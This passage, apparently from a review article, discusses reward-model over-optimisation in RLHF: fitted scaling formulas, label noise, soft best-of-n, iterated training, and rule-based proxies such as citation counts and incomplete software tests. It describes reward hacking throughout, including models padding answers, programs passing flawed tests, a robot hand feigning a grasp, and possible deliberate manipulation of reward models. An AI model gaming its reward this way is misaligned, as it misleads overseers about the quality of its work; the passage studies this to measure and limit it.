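The formulas match at the beginning of the curve because the √K term corresponds to the first term of both 2022 formulas, a d, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The 2026 fits show no obvious sign of the threshold near 2,000 comparisons, although some of the ten models in each fit were trained on fewer than that. Newer starting models may need fewer examples to learn a usable reward.

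The 2022 formulas later turn down, while √min(log M, K) levels off once K reaches log M. They differ mainly because the newer formula describes the best result that a given amount of data allows. The experimenters recorded only each proxy's peak, so the fit excludes any later fall.

The gold score doesn't fall in the theory either. In the proof, the proxy score of an answer is its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. For such a proxy, a policy's average proxy score equals its average gold score, so further optimisation does no harm. A neural network fitted to the same labels has no such guarantee on unfamiliar answers. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log M to avoid over-optimising against the proxy, but the proxy in their proof doesn't make the errors that cause this harm.

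The new formula therefore helps estimate how much reward the data can support, while the old ones describe how an actual proxy behaves as optimisation pressure increases. The 2026 study did not use reinforcement learning, and its largest n, 8,192, may have been too small to reach the peak for the best proxies. If so, the maximum recorded for those proxies is only the value at that n.

### Noisy labels and softer selection

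How a proxy is made can also change the shape of the curve. Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxies, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model. They trained one set on clean labels and another on labels with 25% noise, which presumably means that they reversed a quarter of the labels at random. They then applied best-of-n to 800 prompts, with 12,600 stored answers for each prompt.

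The gold score rose and then fell even with clean labels, but this pattern was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less data. In some runs, the gold score instead declined from the start, so the best choice was n = 1, which means ignoring the proxy. In others, with 20,000 and 80,000 noisy comparisons, it stayed flat or fell at first and then rose at large n. Khalaf and colleagues call this last pattern "reward grokking" and leave its cause to future work. Each setting had only four random seeds, so it is hard to tell how common each pattern is.

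This noise differs from that in the 2026 study, where Aouad and colleagues drew each label from the Bradley–Terry formula. The worse answer therefore won often when two answers were close and rarely when they were far apart. About a third of the labels were reversed, mostly for pairs where the mistake mattered little. If Khalaf and colleagues reversed labels regardless of the gap, they also put errors into easy comparisons. Even then, the better answer would win three-quarters of the time, so a proxy could still learn the right order with unlimited data. The damage must come from having too few comparisons to average out the errors.

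Khalaf and colleagues also ran an artificial test in which the proxy ranked the highest-scoring answers in reverse order and was right about the rest. Best-of-n sampling picks these answers more often as n grows. If the proxy is wrong about only the top 5% of answers, the best of 14 random answers has a 51% chance of being one of them, and the best of 50 has a 92% chance.

One remedy is soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the answer's proxy score, instead of always taking the top scorer. At small α, it is effectively ordinary best-of-n. At fixed α, it approaches the KL-regularised policy as n grows. In the runs where gold reward rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen α matched the peak of ordinary best-of-n and then stayed almost level. The experimenters chose α using gold scores, so the result shows what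 softening can do when the true reward can be checked. If selecting by the proxy lowers the gold score from the start, softening can't raise it, and the best setting gives every answer the same chance of being picked.

### Fresh labels between rounds

A proxy that fails on unfamiliar answers might improve if it could train on them. In iterated training, the experimenter stops after a while, collects new labels on the current policy's answers, fits a new proxy and continues. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. Divide a total distance d into k rounds of length d/k, and assume that a and b are the same in every round and that the distances add up. The total gain is then

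R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Dividing the run into k rounds adds b d log k to the predicted gain. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single run peaks at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.36, while four rounds covering the same distance would gain 3.24. The predicted gain grows without limit as k increases, because each round restarts at d = 0, where the curve is infinitely steep. Gao and colleagues accept that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds.

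In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label answers from a policy with 410 million. The proxy models had 70 million or 160 million parameters. The researchers ran four rounds, each with fresh labels on 1,000 prompts, and repeated nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

Over-optimisation shrank from round to round as the proxies came closer to the gold model. The gains diminished after the third round for most variants, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in all of them. The prediction also implies diminishing returns, because log k grows more slowly as k increases, but its assumptions don't fit the most robust variant, in which each round restarted from the original model and so the distances did not accumulate.

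Training each new proxy on all the labels collected so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size, presumably because the old labels keep the new proxy penalising mistakes that an earlier one had learned to penalise. Restarting each round from the original model was safe but limited how far the policy could improve. Continuing from the previous round's policy kept its progress but also its flaws, and policies that had over-optimised early often failed to recover.

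The proxy is fixed within a round, so a rise and fall in gold score means the same as in the other experiments. Both the proxy and the policy change between rounds, so a higher gold score in round three may come from a better proxy, more training, or both.

### Rules in place of a learned reward

Some proxies are hand-written rules that use no labels or fitting. In *Better Call Reward*, the legal-reasoning study described earlier, the proxy was a weighted sum of standardised counts of case citations (weight 1.0), legal terms (0.7) and words (0.3). It did not measure whether the answer was right. *Better Call Reward* trained a model with 8 billion parameters on this proxy, with a small KL penalty.

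The proxy reward climbed while the true reward stayed near zero, so the two decoupled without the true reward rising and then falling. But the true reward hid a large change because it gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a missing one. On 320 yes-or-no test questions, the share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90% to 11%, and accuracy, counting missing answers as wrong, fell from 50% to 7%. The run therefore looks like a collapse when missing answers count as wrong, but like harmless decoupling under the true reward, which only fell from about 0.10 to 0.03. That drop was small because the model had been close to guessing before training, and a guess earns zero on average.

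Answers seem to have gone missing because responses were cut off before the required answer line, which came last. The proxy kept rewarding extra words beyond the length at which generation stopped, so responses grew to fill the available space. The model may also have learned to avoid committing to an answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but testing the trained model with a higher length limit would. Accuracy was 66% on the roughly 35 test questions the model still answered, up from 56% before training, but that is too few answers to show that its legal reasoning was unharmed.

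*Better Call Reward* also reports that early checkpoints show the same qualitative trade-off as the 2022 curves. Those measurements use 84 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about five percentage points, and a small rise before the fall could easily be due to chance. There is firm evidence only for decoupling during training and a large loss of accuracy by the end.

Incomplete software tests are a more common rule-based proxy, and in theory they produce a different pattern. Suppose a program earns a proxy reward of 1 if it passes the tests, and some wrong programs also pass. The starting model writes a correct program 20% of the time and a wrong one that passes 5% of the time. KL-regularised training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays at four to one, and the true success rate rises steadily from 20% towards 80% as optimisation gets stronger.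 On a harder task, the model might start with 0.1% correct programs and 5% wrong ones that pass. In the limit, 98% of its programs would be wrong but pass the tests, though the success rate would still have risen from 0.1% to 2%.

In this idealised case, incomplete tests limit how much the true reward rises but never make it fall. *SimHack*'s target, the step at which half of the outputs exploit the proxy, would therefore not mark a peak in true reward. But a real network shares its parameters across tasks, so behaviour that earns proxy reward on hard tasks could spread to easy ones that the model used to solve, and the true reward could rise and then fall. The checklist-based run from *Rubric Dropout* shows that proxies built from explicit criteria can produce this rise and fall.

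### What a gold model leaves out

The difference between human judgement and a proxy has two parts:

human − proxy = (human − gold) + (gold − proxy)

A gold-model experiment measures only the over-optimisation caused by differences between the proxy and the gold model. If the proxy were an exact copy of the gold model, the experiment would find no over-optimisation, however poorly the gold model reflected what people think. In the conference version of the 2022 paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) therefore describe the measured over-optimisation as a lower bound, and expect the underestimate to grow as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. Their largest proxy was half the size of the gold model. In the 2026 study, the gold model was more than 17 times as large as the largest proxy and came from a different family, so they probably share fewer errors.

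"Lower bound" may be slightly too strong, because the two kinds of error could cancel on some answers. But selection for high proxy scores tends to favour answers where the errors add up. For example, if the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, the policy will write longer and longer ones and both scores will rise, though human readers might have lost patience much earlier. The gold model was also trained on human judgements of ordinary answers, and nobody has checked its scores on the strange answers that appear late in training. A change in gold score at that stage might not reflect a matching change in quality.

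Khalaf et al. and Aouad et al. added random errors to gold labels, but human raters also make consistent mistakes, which more data doesn't average out. Raters can also approve of something that only looks right. Gao et al. mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

They also did not expect their GPT-3 models to be able to deliberately manipulate a reward model, and warned that the fitted curves might not hold for systems that can.
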